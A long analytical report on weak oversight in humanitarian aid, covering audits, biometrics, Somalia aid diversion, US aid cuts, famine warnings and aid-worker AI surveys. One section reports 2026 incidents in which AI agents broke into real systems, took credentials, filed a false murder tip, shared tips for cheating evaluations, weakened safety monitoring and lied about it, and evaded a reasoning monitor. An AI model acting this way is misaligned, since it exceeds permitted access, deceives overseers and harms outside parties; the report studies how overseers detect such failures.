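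To reduce this risk, Wouter Lueks and colleagues at the CISPA research centre in Germany worked with the ICRC on a method that checks only whether a person has already registered, without gathering all the data in one place. Biometric Update's *ICRC develops decentralized biometric deduplication method for humanitarian aid* (2024) describes the design. The method would still need testing in a camp with dusty scanners and a poor connection.

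Data minimisation by one agency also does not restrict what others collect or share. Bangladesh had collected Rohingya biometrics itself in 2017, before the joint registration, and could have sent them to Myanmar regardless of what UNHCR stored. The ICRC's biometrics policy did not prevent the breach of its own data, and a name and location can endanger a detainee's family even without a fingerprint.

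The ban may not be permanent. Hayes and Marelli (2023), who worked on the policy at the ICRC, describe it as ruling out central databases "in the short term", and the organisation's directors must review it at least every three years. Under an exception for emergencies, the ICRC may also temporarily take over another agency's biometric system if fighting or government restrictions stop that agency from working, so that people keep getting aid. Staff then have up to six months to complete an impact assessment and propose how to bring the system into line with the policy. During that time, the ICRC could be holding the kind of database it otherwise forbids, in a place where another agency has just been forced to stop work.

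## AI agent incidents of 2026: who noticed and how long it took

The Red Cross needed 70 days to identify its breach. In 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took about as long to notice some of the things their own agents had done on other people's computers, even though they had logs of those actions. The best-documented incidents happened during training, testing or internal use, often without the safeguards of a released product, so they are weak evidence about how often released products misbehave. They are better evidence about how well overseers notice problems, because both companies are among the richest AI developers and have skilled staff and reliable connections.

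### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's universal health care system. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) that the model had run commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and written files, but had not accessed anyone's medical records.

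OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because of another incident. In July, one of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI then searched its earlier training and evaluation runs for other victims. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

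| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
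| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 more to report it. The search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so limited capacity may explain much of the first delay, but it is a weaker excuse for the second. OpenAI may have been checking its findings, but the portal apparently still had the same weakness in September, and somebody with worse intentions could have used it. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

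Services Australia lost some time too. OpenAI's email arrived early on a Thursday, but staff didn't see it until almost 36 hours later and began to validate it after the weekend. The email was also misleading. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among what the model had retrieved.

The agency has a security centre that works around the clock, so it might have been able to catch the agent itself, but there is no sign that it did so in the 12 weeks before the email. Auditors had already found other weaknesses there. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that a national audit found the agency's privacy arrangements inadequate for the risks it faced. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that a 2023 internal audit found staff were missing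 the 30-day legal deadline for assessing data breaches. Both audits concerned privacy procedures, so they do not explain why nobody noticed an intruder.

Deputy prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" and the delay in reporting utterly unacceptable, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Marles also said the system had not been compromised in any way, which is hard to reconcile with a model running commands and writing files on it. Prime minister Anthony Albanese said more cautiously that there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the agency's network (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

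### A false tip about a murder

On the night of 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was from the Philadelphia police, about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form as a possible witness who remembered seeing someone matching the description near the scene. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

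Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police department called this two-month delay "unacceptable", according to WKSN's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The full delay was 81 days, almost the same as in Australia, but here nearly all of it passed before anyone at the company knew.

The police system had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why, so it is unclear whether the filter would stop a more detailed tip. A detective who read the tip might have found it useless, but vague tips from strangers are common on such a page, so the police would probably never have discovered on their own that an AI model had written it.

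Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases it had found of this and similar behaviour had minimal real-world impact. As far as anyone knows, that is fair for the Philadelphia tip. But a police safeguard limited the harm, and the police did not know they were overseeing an AI agent.

### Who noticed first

Most of the affected organisations did not notice the intrusions. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and none had detected the intrusion before Anthropic told them (Fortune (2026)). In one case, Claude obtained and used a security company's credentials, so even specialists can miss an agent's activity. Hugging Face is the main exception. Fortune (2026) reported in August that it had detected the intrusion from an OpenAI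 test on its own, while OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test.

| Incident | Who noticed | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | Up to 54 days |
| Philadelphia tip | Anthropic | 72 days |
| Intrusion by an early Claude Opus 4.6 in January | Anthropic, while preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator | About 7 months |
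| Unsanctioned actions in a British government test | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test | 3 days |

The British case shows that overseers can work much faster. On 25 July, the institute began testing models from OpenAI and another developer with internet access. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI (2026). It helped that they could see data leaving the system and could stop the test themselves. The institute had also helped cause the problem by not telling the agents clearly how they could use the internet. It informed OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detection.

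In other cases, one discovery led to another. The Hugging Face intrusion led OpenAI to look for other victims, and it found the Medicare breach. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. In Congo, GiveDirectly's auditors similarly found signs of fraud in Ituri before the charity recognised the theft in South Kivu. When overseers search old records only after a discovery elsewhere, the delay depends partly on when that discovery occurs.

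Outsiders also found that agents had been using a public German wiki as a message board for two months, sharing tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations. The Next Web wrote in September that manual audits and outside researchers with a search engine had uncovered the two companies' cases, and that automated detection had uncovered none of them.

### Why well-funded overseers missed them

Before the summer, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Claude broke into real systems in four tests, which involved four different models. The common cause was that the outside partner that built all four test environments had mistakenly left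 them connected to the internet.

Anthropic was also short of human attention. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each environment the software flagged, and some reviewers dismissed valid warnings as false alarms, much as Penda's clinicians rejected valid red alerts. Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Its spending had increased the amount of work to review as well as its capacity to review it, so an aid agency with far fewer tasks could have a shorter queue.

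Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three intrusions it reported in July. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another set, which checks a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst incident. The model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real, and these monitors relied on that description.

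GiveDirectly had a similar weakness when it relied on records written by the employees it was checking. Investigators in Congo confirmed the theft with the telecom company's payment data, and data transfers triggered the British institute's alarm. In both cases, overseers had evidence that did not depend on the overseen party's own account.

Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to hide evidence in these four incidents, whereas the thieves in Congo suppressed complaints. A later OpenAI case is more like the Congo theft. ABC News reported in October that, according to OpenAI, two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one had then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be benign over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

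### What the developers stopped and disclosed

In August, Anthropic said it had temporarily paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and some of its riskier training. The October review covered ordinary tasks such as searching the web and filling in forms. In most of the cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task as instructed. After the review, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures.

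A developer can stop an internal test with little harm to anyone outside the company, which was not true of WFP's suspension of food aid in Sana'a. Anthropic's decision is therefore good evidence that it could act once it knew about a problem, but it does not show whether a developer would withdraw a faulty product that clinics or aid agencies use every day.

OpenAI introduced a voluntary reporting system on 16 September, starting with six cases (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). Because the system is voluntary, OpenAI decides which cases to publish. Earlier in September, it had argued that the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such incidents, and had not said when it learned about the wiki (Fortune (2026)). By mid-October, it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini (2026)),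 the last four involved financial, medical and government data, and OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate

These reports are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, and their dates show how quickly overseers responded, but they leave out every case that nobody detected. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of tests that also had internet access, including the January intrusion. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to examine more closely, and Claude found no further incidents as serious.

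The first three incidents involved six test runs, or roughly one in 23,500 of the transcripts in the first search. The fourth incident brings the total to seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts in the second search. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower only because that search included huge numbers of transcripts from tasks with little opportunity for this kind of failure. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, since the intrusions happened with cybersecurity safeguards off.

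Even the larger search did not settle whether other kinds of failure had occurred. Anthropic published its results on 9 September, more than seven weeks after the false murder tip, which nobody had yet discovered. The company considers the tip much less serious than the intrusions, so its statement was not necessarily wrong.

Recreating an incident can measure how often a model acts harmfully in that one situation. When Anthropic simulated its worst case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These figures help to compare models, but Anthropic is unsure how well they predict behaviour outside a simulation.

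### Independent checks on the developers

If developers choose what to publish, independent investigators need access to what they leave out. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the four intrusions. METR got at least eight weeks, transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from employees. Both sides must agree to any extension, so Anthropic could in principle refuse one, although it says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. Preparation for the investigation had already turned up the January intrusion, which Anthropic's first search had missed.

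A developer's first account of an incident can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described the three intrusions as closer to operational failures, and thought its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour reckless. Anthropic publicly corrected its account, but for almost six weeks outsiders had only the milder one. An evaluator who already had the transcripts could have challenged that account sooner.

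Two outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute and the cybersecurity testing company Irregular, also reported incidents to OpenAI that summer. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that a misconfigured test had let OpenAI's models reach the internet. One model had broken into a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. Irregular paused the tests and began an audit. As far as the published dates show, both testers told OpenAI within a week of finding the problem, but each was investigating a test it had run itself. Irregular also reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment, so one tester's mistake can affect the checks on several companies.

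Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In its September article on the wiki, Fortune reported an allegation that OpenAI executives had pressured employees to keep quiet about the incident. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees.

Tips often reveal problems, as they do with fraud, so an employer that makes staff afraid to speak can lose one of its best ways of finding them. A company can have good reasons to protect confidential information even from an evaluator it trusts, but Anthropic's permission for employees to share it with METR removes one reason for them to stay silent.

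## Auditors, outside monitors and review committees under strain

METR investigated Anthropic's agents after the company had already found intrusions, but auditors usually start without a known disaster. They choose a system that handles a lot of money or carries a lot of risk, compare how people use it with the organisation's own rules, and rate what they find. Audits can therefore reveal weaknesses that have not yet hurt anyone, which post-mortems leave out. Repeated audits can also show whether an organisation fixes the weaknesses it learns about. Audits are poorer evidence of harm, because an auditor who finds a weakness rarely knows whether anyone has exploited it.

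### Rules that WFP's offices did not follow

In August and September 2017, the World Food Programme's internal auditors examined how, in the year to June, the agency had handled information about the people it feeds. WFP's *Internal Audit of Beneficiary Management* (2017) found that its data protection policies matched good international practice, but its offices had not implemented them. Above Whispers' *Audit Exposes UN Food Agency Poor Data-Handling* (2018), a repost of a story by the news service IRIN, reported that recipients had not given informed consent and that staff routinely copied personal data without encryption or a password. One partner organisation had recorded people's religion. The auditors did not say where, but they had visited Myanmar, where the army was driving out the Rohingya that autumn.

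The auditors rated WFP's management of recipients "partially satisfactory/major improvement needed", the second-lowest of four grades. In a parallel audit, they gave the technical controls in SCOPE, WFP's registration software, a better grade, "some improvement needed" (WFP (2017)).

A serious finding can seem much less serious by the time it reaches the top of an organisation. WFP's *Annual report of the Inspector General* (2018) told the agency's board that the year's work had revealed "no significant weaknesses" that would seriously compromise WFP's objectives. That opinion covered the whole agency, so it does not contradict the poor rating, but a board member who read only the opinion would not have learned about the unencrypted lists. Further down, the report notes that WFP had not decided what rates of inclusion and exclusion error it would accept. Country managers therefore had no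 standard for judging when a recipient list was too inaccurate to use.

WFP's managers accepted the rating and expected to deal with every finding by the end of November 2019, according to their *Management comments to the internal Audit of Beneficiary Management (AR/17/17)* (2018).

### Controls that country offices could switch off

The auditors returned to SCOPE in late 2020, when it held almost 63.8 million identities. WFP's *Internal Audit of SCOPE* (2021) gives the system the same grade that the 2017 audit gave recipient management. Most country offices had assessed privacy risks only after installing the system, and the auditors noted that this confirmed their earlier results. Some of these assessments may have predated the 2019 deadline, but WFP had not fixed the problem quickly.

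SCOPE was the only WFP-run system in which the auditors had found demonstrable protections for recipients' data, and its controls worked in a test environment. But country offices could change or turn off some of these controls when they interfered with a programme. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some offices relaxed fingerprint checks without properly informing headquarters. Temporary exceptions can also be hard to end. In one country office, staff struggled to restart biometric checks for people receiving food, and still managed most of them offline at the end of the period that WFP (2021) covers.

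Offices were also slow to update the software. In October 2020, staff and partners made 41% of registrations with an outdated version of the mobile app. The auditors cited a review of WFP's Somalia office as evidence that old versions had led to mass manipulation of data and fraud.

WFP staff had to verify and approve each payment list. But where the software lacked certain automatic checks, the auditors wrote, these staff had "no means to reasonably detect anomalies" in individual transactions. They could check only that the list as a whole looked coherent. A country director could also let one employee hold duties that WFP normally separates, such as preparing and approving a payment, for up to six months. The director could renew the exception, and the regional office did not have to review it. The auditors linked this problem to staff shortages, so losing staff can remove a check that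 is meant to be independent.

Because of the pandemic, the auditors worked remotely, interviewing staff and reading documents from nine country offices. They could test the software from Rome but could not observe whether clerks shared passwords or skipped fingerprint scans.

### How long repairs took

WFP gave itself until June 2023, more than two years after the audit, to make several of the most urgent fixes. That same month it suspended food aid across Ethiopia over allegations that people were diverting food. WFP had missed the chance to act on a different finding from the 2021 audit, that it had no organisation-wide method for digitally tracking food, as opposed to cash, to the people who received it. It began building one, SCOPE In-Kind, only after the suspension.

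By the end of June 2025, Ethiopia was the only country where the World Food Programme (WFP) had finished introducing its SCOPE software for in-kind food distributions, according to WFP's *Review of SCOPE In-Kind Rollout* (2025). WFP had not yet defined how staff should reconcile the food sent to a distribution point with the food each household received. Without such a rule, two offices could use the same software and disagree about whether food was missing.

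The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) audits UNHCR from outside the refugee agency. Its *Audit of the Biometric Identity Management System* (2016) asked UNHCR to develop operational guidelines on data protection and give country offices more help with the system. This was more than a year before UNHCR began the joint registration of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. OIOS lists four of the audit's six important recommendations as implemented, but this does not establish that staff in a camp followed the new guidance.

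| Audit or review | Rating | A main weakness | Evidence of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WFP recipient management, 2017 | Major improvement needed | Offices did not follow data protection rules | Auditors found late privacy assessments again in 2021 |
| WFP's SCOPE, 2021 | Major improvement needed | Country offices could switch off controls | Some deadlines ran to June 2023 |
| WFP's SCOPE In-Kind, 2025 | None | No rule for reconciling food with households | Introduction complete in one country by June 2025 |
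| UNHCR's biometric system, 2016 | None | Too little guidance on use and data protection | Four of six important recommendations listed as implemented |

OIOS lists eight important recommendations from its later audit of UNHCR's main registration database, *Audit of the use of the Profile Global Registration System* (2024), and none of them as implemented. UNHCR may have done work that OIOS has not yet accepted or recorded. Still, both WFP's internal auditors and OIOS could only recommend repairs, agree dates for them and report delays.

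The number of WFP's audit actions past their deadline fell from 74 to 16 during 2017, while the number still unfinished rose from 196 to 202. WFP had postponed some deadlines to 2018, which may explain part of the drop in overdue actions.

Auditors can cover only a small part of a large agency. WFP's internal auditors had identified 180 parts of the organisation they could audit, and they issued 18 audit reports in 2017. At the end of that year, 6 of the 29 professional posts in the inspector general's office were vacant. OIOS completed 15 audits and advisory reviews of UNHCR in 2024–2025, down from 25 the year before, according to UNHCR (2025). The drop may mean less checking overall or larger individual checks, but it leaves more country offices unexamined in any one year.

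Auditors can sometimes measure a problem precisely by comparing databases. During an audit of UNHCR's work in Ukraine, OIOS found 154 people registered in more than one country operation, according to The Geneva Observer's *Buying and Spending in a Country at War*. They had received $114,158 in total, or about $741 each, a small share of the aid. OIOS could find these duplicate registrations without visiting the people concerned, but comparing databases does not reveal theft that happens after a correct payment.

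### Somalia: taking aid after delivery

In 2017, the World Food Programme's auditors gave its Somalia operations their top rating, "satisfactory". Five years later, during a severe drought, the UN began receiving reports that people in camps for the displaced were being forced to give up their aid. Secretary-General António Guterres commissioned an investigation, in which UN bodies and an independent audit firm examined 55 camps and found evidence of diversion in every one. The UN never published the report, so *Aid diversion and corruption in Somalia*, from the Norwegian anti-corruption research centre U4, pieces together the findings from journalists and other researchers.

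Landowners, clan leaders, police and other local authorities in Somalia effectively taxed aid. They threatened to arrest or beat people who refused to pay, or to cut off their aid, according to *UN probes pay-for-aid scam in Somalia* (Lynch, 2023). Many families gave up as much as half their cash.

People in Mogadishu and Baidoa described one typical arrangement to researchers. A camp owner took 10% of a payment to a family for rent, 10% for security and 20% as profit, and another 10% went to employees of the local authority, a charity or the UN. The family kept half. In the camps of Galkaio, according to another study, families kept only a third.

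Aid agencies in Somalia already used biometric registration, but Garowe Online's *Widespread theft of aid deliveries in Somalia Sparks International Concern* describes the safeguards as inadequate. As in Jharkhand's ration shops, a fingerprint proved only that the right person had come to collect the aid. In Somalia, others took a share after the recipient had collected it. An overseer checking the database would have seen the correct amount go to the right person on schedule, and would have had no reason to investigate.

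Fingerprint scans also could not correct an unfair list, because they could not identify hungry families whom camp managers never sent to be scanned. Agencies had let the managers register recipients, and some managers favoured dominant clans and shut out people from minority groups.

As in Congo, complaints were an unreliable safeguard because the people who took the aid could punish those who reported them. Two recipients told Reuters about thefts only on condition of anonymity. One said camp leaders took people's food even though government security forces guarded the distribution. The camp's chairman denied this and said he had seen no recent looting.

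### How much was stolen, and was it all theft?

The independent assessment described diversion as "widespread and systemic", while the UN bodies were more cautious about its scale. UN agencies had delivered much of the aid and had a reputation to protect, so there is reason to give the outside firm's judgement more weight. But neither had a national figure. The UN report did not try to quantify the loss, according to Arab News' *EU temporarily holds back food aid in Somalia*, and evidence from 55 camps cannot give a national rate unless the camps were chosen to represent the country. Counter Extremism Project's *Opaque Operations* cites estimates from 5% to 50%, a range so wide that a donor could use it to justify either continuing or stopping aid.

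Some experts also dispute that the payments are simply extortion. The consultant Erik Bryld argued in 2023 that camp owners invest in land and services that the state does not provide, and that residents who got nothing in return would move to another camp. In the Mogadishu and Baidoa interviews, some residents called the payments reasonable, while others said they faced reprisals if they complained.

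The answer depends largely on whether a family can refuse to pay, or leave, without losing its aid. If a camp manager can remove a family from the list, the family's agreement means little. But part of the payment covers the cost of the land, and if agencies stopped the payments without finding another way to cover it, owners might evict the residents. PeaceRep, a research group that includes Somalia specialists, adds that focusing only on camp managers misses the wider local power networks that profit from aid.

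In 2023, UN agencies, charities and donors agreed on ten priority actions. An official evaluation in 2025 reported progress on them, but the plan is confidential, so outsiders cannot check that progress against it. U4 describes the response as favouring technical fixes, such as better recipient selection and complaint channels. Those may improve the recipient lists, but finding out whether families keep their money would require someone outside the camp managers' control to ask residents privately, some days after a payment, how much they have left.

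### Watching from a distance

Many agencies work in such places through remote management. Senior staff run a programme from a safer city or another country, and rely on local employees, partner organisations and third-party monitors. Sagmeister and colleagues found cases of invented visits and of monitors who had grown too close to the people they checked.

Spot checks can catch an invented visit, but a monitor's lack of independence is harder to detect. A 2016 Transparency International study, cited by the Counter Extremism Project, reported that staff of the organisations delivering or overseeing aid in Somalia were sometimes among the people taking a share of recipients' cash.

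Honest monitors can also miss problems by checking in the wrong place. A monitor who counted the people collecting cash at a Somali camp and checked their fingerprints could truthfully report that the distribution went perfectly, even if something went wrong elsewhere.

An agency may learn little about a problem even when its managers and auditors have all noticed it, as happened in South Sudan. In 2018, auditors at the World Food Programme (WFP) wrote that they, local managers and headquarters had all identified WFP food on sale in markets. The country office had held several special inquiries but could not establish how much food was leaking, or from where. It assumed that recipients were selling their own rations, but could not confirm this. The distinction matters because recipients who sell some of their grain, perhaps to buy medicine, have still received their aid, whereas theft deprives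 them of it.

WFP's own limited capacity to monitor was part of the difficulty. Its *Internal Audit of Monitoring* (2018) attributes this to too few skilled staff, a low priority for funding, and a habit of collecting data for corporate reports at the expense of decisions in the field. Such an agency can hire monitors but may have no one with time to question their findings.

The number of monitoring visits is a poor measure of oversight. In North Korea, auditors found that the World Food Programme had overstated how many monitoring trips it made, and that government employees seconded to the agency helped run UN networks and databases (Fox News' *UN food program inflated amount of oversight*). More visits would not have solved the second problem, because the government being monitored was involved in keeping the records.

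### The dismissal of USAID's inspector general

The United States had been the largest humanitarian donor, and its aid agency, USAID, had an inspector general whose office audited and investigated its spending. In January 2025, the new Trump administration froze most foreign aid and began sending USAID's staff home.

On 10 February, the inspector general's office published a notice warning that existing controls on humanitarian aid were largely "nonoperational" because of the staff cuts and confusion about which programmes could continue and what staff could say to partners. About $8.2 billion in humanitarian funds remained unspent. The unit that checked partner organisations for links to terrorist groups could not work because its staff had been told to stay away. USAID was also less able to monitor aid and respond to reports of theft.

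The White House dismissed the inspector general, Paul Martin, the next day. It gave no public reason, so the timing suggests retaliation but does not prove it. US law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive explanation before removing an inspector general, but the White House removed Martin without either.

The office acted unusually quickly. Its notice described the damage within three weeks of the freeze, while officials could still have restored the vetting staff. It could do this because it had its own employees and did not need USAID's managers to approve its findings. But the president could remove the head of the office, and his administration was also causing USAID to lose the people who would have repaired its failed controls.

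### Aid and staffing cuts in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes. The State Department took over what remained on 1 July. Other donors were also cutting aid. The UN's humanitarian appeals for 2025 had raised about $12 billion by December, the lowest total in a decade. For 2026, the UN asked for $33 billion but told donors to give priority to a smaller $23 billion plan for 87 million people.

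UN agencies also cut staff. WFP planned in April 2025 to cut up to 6,000 jobs, or 25–30% of its workforce. UNHCR had lost nearly 5,000 employees by October, more than a quarter of its staff. Guterres proposed cutting almost a fifth of the posts in the UN's regular budget for 2026.

These totals do not show how many of the lost jobs involved oversight. If an agency halved both its aid and its auditors, each auditor would have the same amount of spending to check. But some checks need a minimum number of people, however small the programme is. For example, an office needs at least two finance staff to have one prepare a payment and the other approve it.

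UNHCR's fraud controls were already weak before its deepest cuts. OIOS (2026) audited the controls for 2022–2024 and found an outdated framework and no clearly defined leadership. UNHCR recognised most of the problems but had not yet developed a coordinated response, and it then had to develop one with a much smaller staff.

### Two judges of famine

Famine warnings are also a form of oversight, because they can show that a government is blocking food or that donors have sent too little. Two bodies whose analyses are very influential came under political pressure at almost the same time.

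The US government set up the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) in 1985 and funds it. The Famine Review Committee is a small group of independent experts who check the evidence when analysts suspect a famine. The committee is part of the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, charities and other organisations, including FEWS NET. Under the IPC's usual definition, an area is in famine when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger, alone or combined with disease.

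On 23 December 2024, FEWS NET warned that famine was unfolding in the North Gaza governorate, where it assumed 65,000 to 75,000 people remained. Jacob Lew, the US ambassador to Israel, called the alert irresponsible and cited an Israeli estimate of 5,000 to 9,000 people and a UN estimate of 10,000 to 15,000. USAID asked FEWS NET to withdraw the alert, which it did within days.

Lew had raised a fair technical question, but it did not settle the matter. The death threshold for famine is a rate, equal to 14 deaths a day among 70,000 people or 2 among 10,000, so a smaller population can still be in famine. But if most residents had left, FEWS NET's estimates of how much food each person had could also have been wrong. Former officials and aid groups objected mainly that the dispute ended with the organisation that paid for the analysis asking for its removal.

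The Famine Review Committee had handled a similar disagreement openly in June 2024, when it reviewed an earlier FEWS NET analysis that found famine was possible or likely in northern Gaza that spring. The committee rejected the conclusion because the evidence was too uncertain, and noted that FEWS NET had left out some commercial food and flour for bakeries. It published its reasons, and FEWS NET's analysis remained available, so readers could judge both.

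A month after the withdrawn alert, the aid freeze stopped FEWS NET's work altogether and its website went offline. It returned in mid-2025, after the US government restored support. FEWS NET had long been able to publish warnings that a hungry country's government disliked, because it did not need that government's consent, but it had no comparable protection from its only major funder.

The Famine Review Committee's findings of famine in five areas of Sudan came out the day after FEWS NET issued its alert, even though Sudan's government had just suspended its participation in the IPC, accusing it of unreliable reporting. In August 2025, the committee also confirmed famine in the Gaza governorate, which includes Gaza City. Israel's government denied that there was a famine, said the findings relied on Hamas, and accused the IPC of lowering the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15%. The IPC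 answered that the 15% threshold is for measurements of children's upper arms and the 30% threshold is for weight for height, and that its rules already allowed either.

Other critics think the committee is too cautious. The definition of famine includes deaths, so the committee may confirm one only after many people have died, and donors who wait for that confirmation will respond late. The committee can also change its assessment when conditions improve. In December 2025, after a ceasefire had let more food in, the IPC reported that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

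The committee could continue because the IPC has several funders and many partners, and neither Sudan nor Israel could order it to take down a report. Critics could also make specific objections because the thresholds were published. But the committee depends on data that other people collect, and a government can still keep surveyors out. In Gaza, the health system could no longer record deaths reliably, so the committee had to infer from other evidence that the death rate had passed the threshold.

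## Surveys of aid workers, and the policies their organisations have

Surveys can reach thousands of people across the aid sector, including staff of small local groups that auditors rarely visit. But they record only what people report about their own work, whereas auditors examine one agency closely. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy, which trains aid workers online, has run two surveys on AI with Data Friendly Space, the organisation behind the GANNET crisis-analysis tool.

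### Who answered

The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025) surveyed 2,539 people in 144 countries and territories in May and June 2025. Its follow-up, *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), collected 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries in January 2026. Nearly half the respondents to each survey worked in sub-Saharan Africa.

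Both samples were self-selected. In 2025, the organisers advertised through their networks, social media and newsletters, and anyone who felt connected to the sector could take part. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy acknowledges that its respondents, many of whom probably came from its learning platform, were likely to have better digital skills and a more positive view of technology than most aid workers. An online survey also misses people with poor internet access.

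The 2026 figure of 75% of respondents using AI daily or weekly is therefore probably too high for the whole sector. It is good evidence that regular use is common among people the Academy can reach, in many countries and kinds of organisation, but it is not a reliable estimate of the share of all aid workers who use AI. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same problem.

In the 2025 survey, 21.8% of respondents said their organisation had a formal AI policy. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *The humanitarian sector's AI paradox* reports this as the share of organisations with a policy. But if fifty people from one UN agency took part, that agency was counted fifty times, and some of them may not have known about its policy.

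### What changed in eight months

Some questions appeared in both surveys, so their answers can be compared:

| Respondents who said that... | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They use AI at work daily or weekly | 70% | 75% |
| Their organisation has a formal AI policy | 22% | 23% |
| They have had training led by their organisation | 32% | 34% |
| They are AI experts | 4% | 3% |
| AI has improved efficiency | 47% | 65% |
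| AI has led to better decisions | 38% | 54% |

Even if both samples had been random, changes of up to about 3 percentage points could be due to chance, so the surveys give no good evidence that policies or training became more common. Regular use rose by more than that, and confidence by much more, although different people may have answered the second time.

Respondents may have grown more confident because the tools improved, or because they had learned to use them. They may also have started to trust AI more without checking it any better. Their answers do not show which of these happened, because someone who misses an error will remember the task as a success.

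In 2026, 30% of respondents said they used AI agents. The 2025 survey did not record agent use. The 30% figure may be too high, because some respondents may have counted ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the 2025 report's glossary called "commercial AI agents". The 2026 note reserves "agents" for technology that takes actions on a user's behalf.

### AI use that nobody approved

The 2025 survey gives indirect evidence of "shadow AI", the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy reported that many regular users had no backing from their organisations, with 7% working for organisations that did not intend to adopt AI and 17% for organisations that planned to but had not started. These people did not necessarily break a rule, since their employers may never have told them what they could use. The figures also omit anyone who uses a forbidden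 tool at an organisation that has approved a different one.

The Academy also interviewed six respondents, and their accounts show why managers might miss such use. An aid worker in Yemen had used AI to create a spreadsheet template that removes duplicate names from recipient lists. The team protected people's data by not uploading the list. But if the template treated two families with the same phone number as one, it could remove a family entitled to aid. A manager who saw only the finished list would not know that AI had helped produce it.

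Another interviewee, in Lebanon, had paid for and built an AI agent to handle sensitive data more safely. Shadow AI use can therefore be more careful than the usual practice, but it leaves the organisation dependent on one employee, who may take the tool and the knowledge of how it works to another job.

Most interviewees from international organisations would speak only anonymously, and a typical concern was "I'm not authorized to discuss AI on behalf of my organization". Six people cannot represent the sector, but their caution suggests that a strict policy could make unapproved use harder to find. McElhinney and colleagues advise agencies to bring existing AI use into the open and let staff raise concerns without penalty.

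An organisation without an AI policy may still check its AI's work. *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research, information management* (Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala, 2026) describes ACCORD, a department of the Austrian Red Cross that compiles information about asylum seekers' home countries. ACCORD uses a version of ChatGPT to draft summaries, and the staff who check them have caught and corrected details that the model invented. In December 2025, the department had no framework of its own for using AI.

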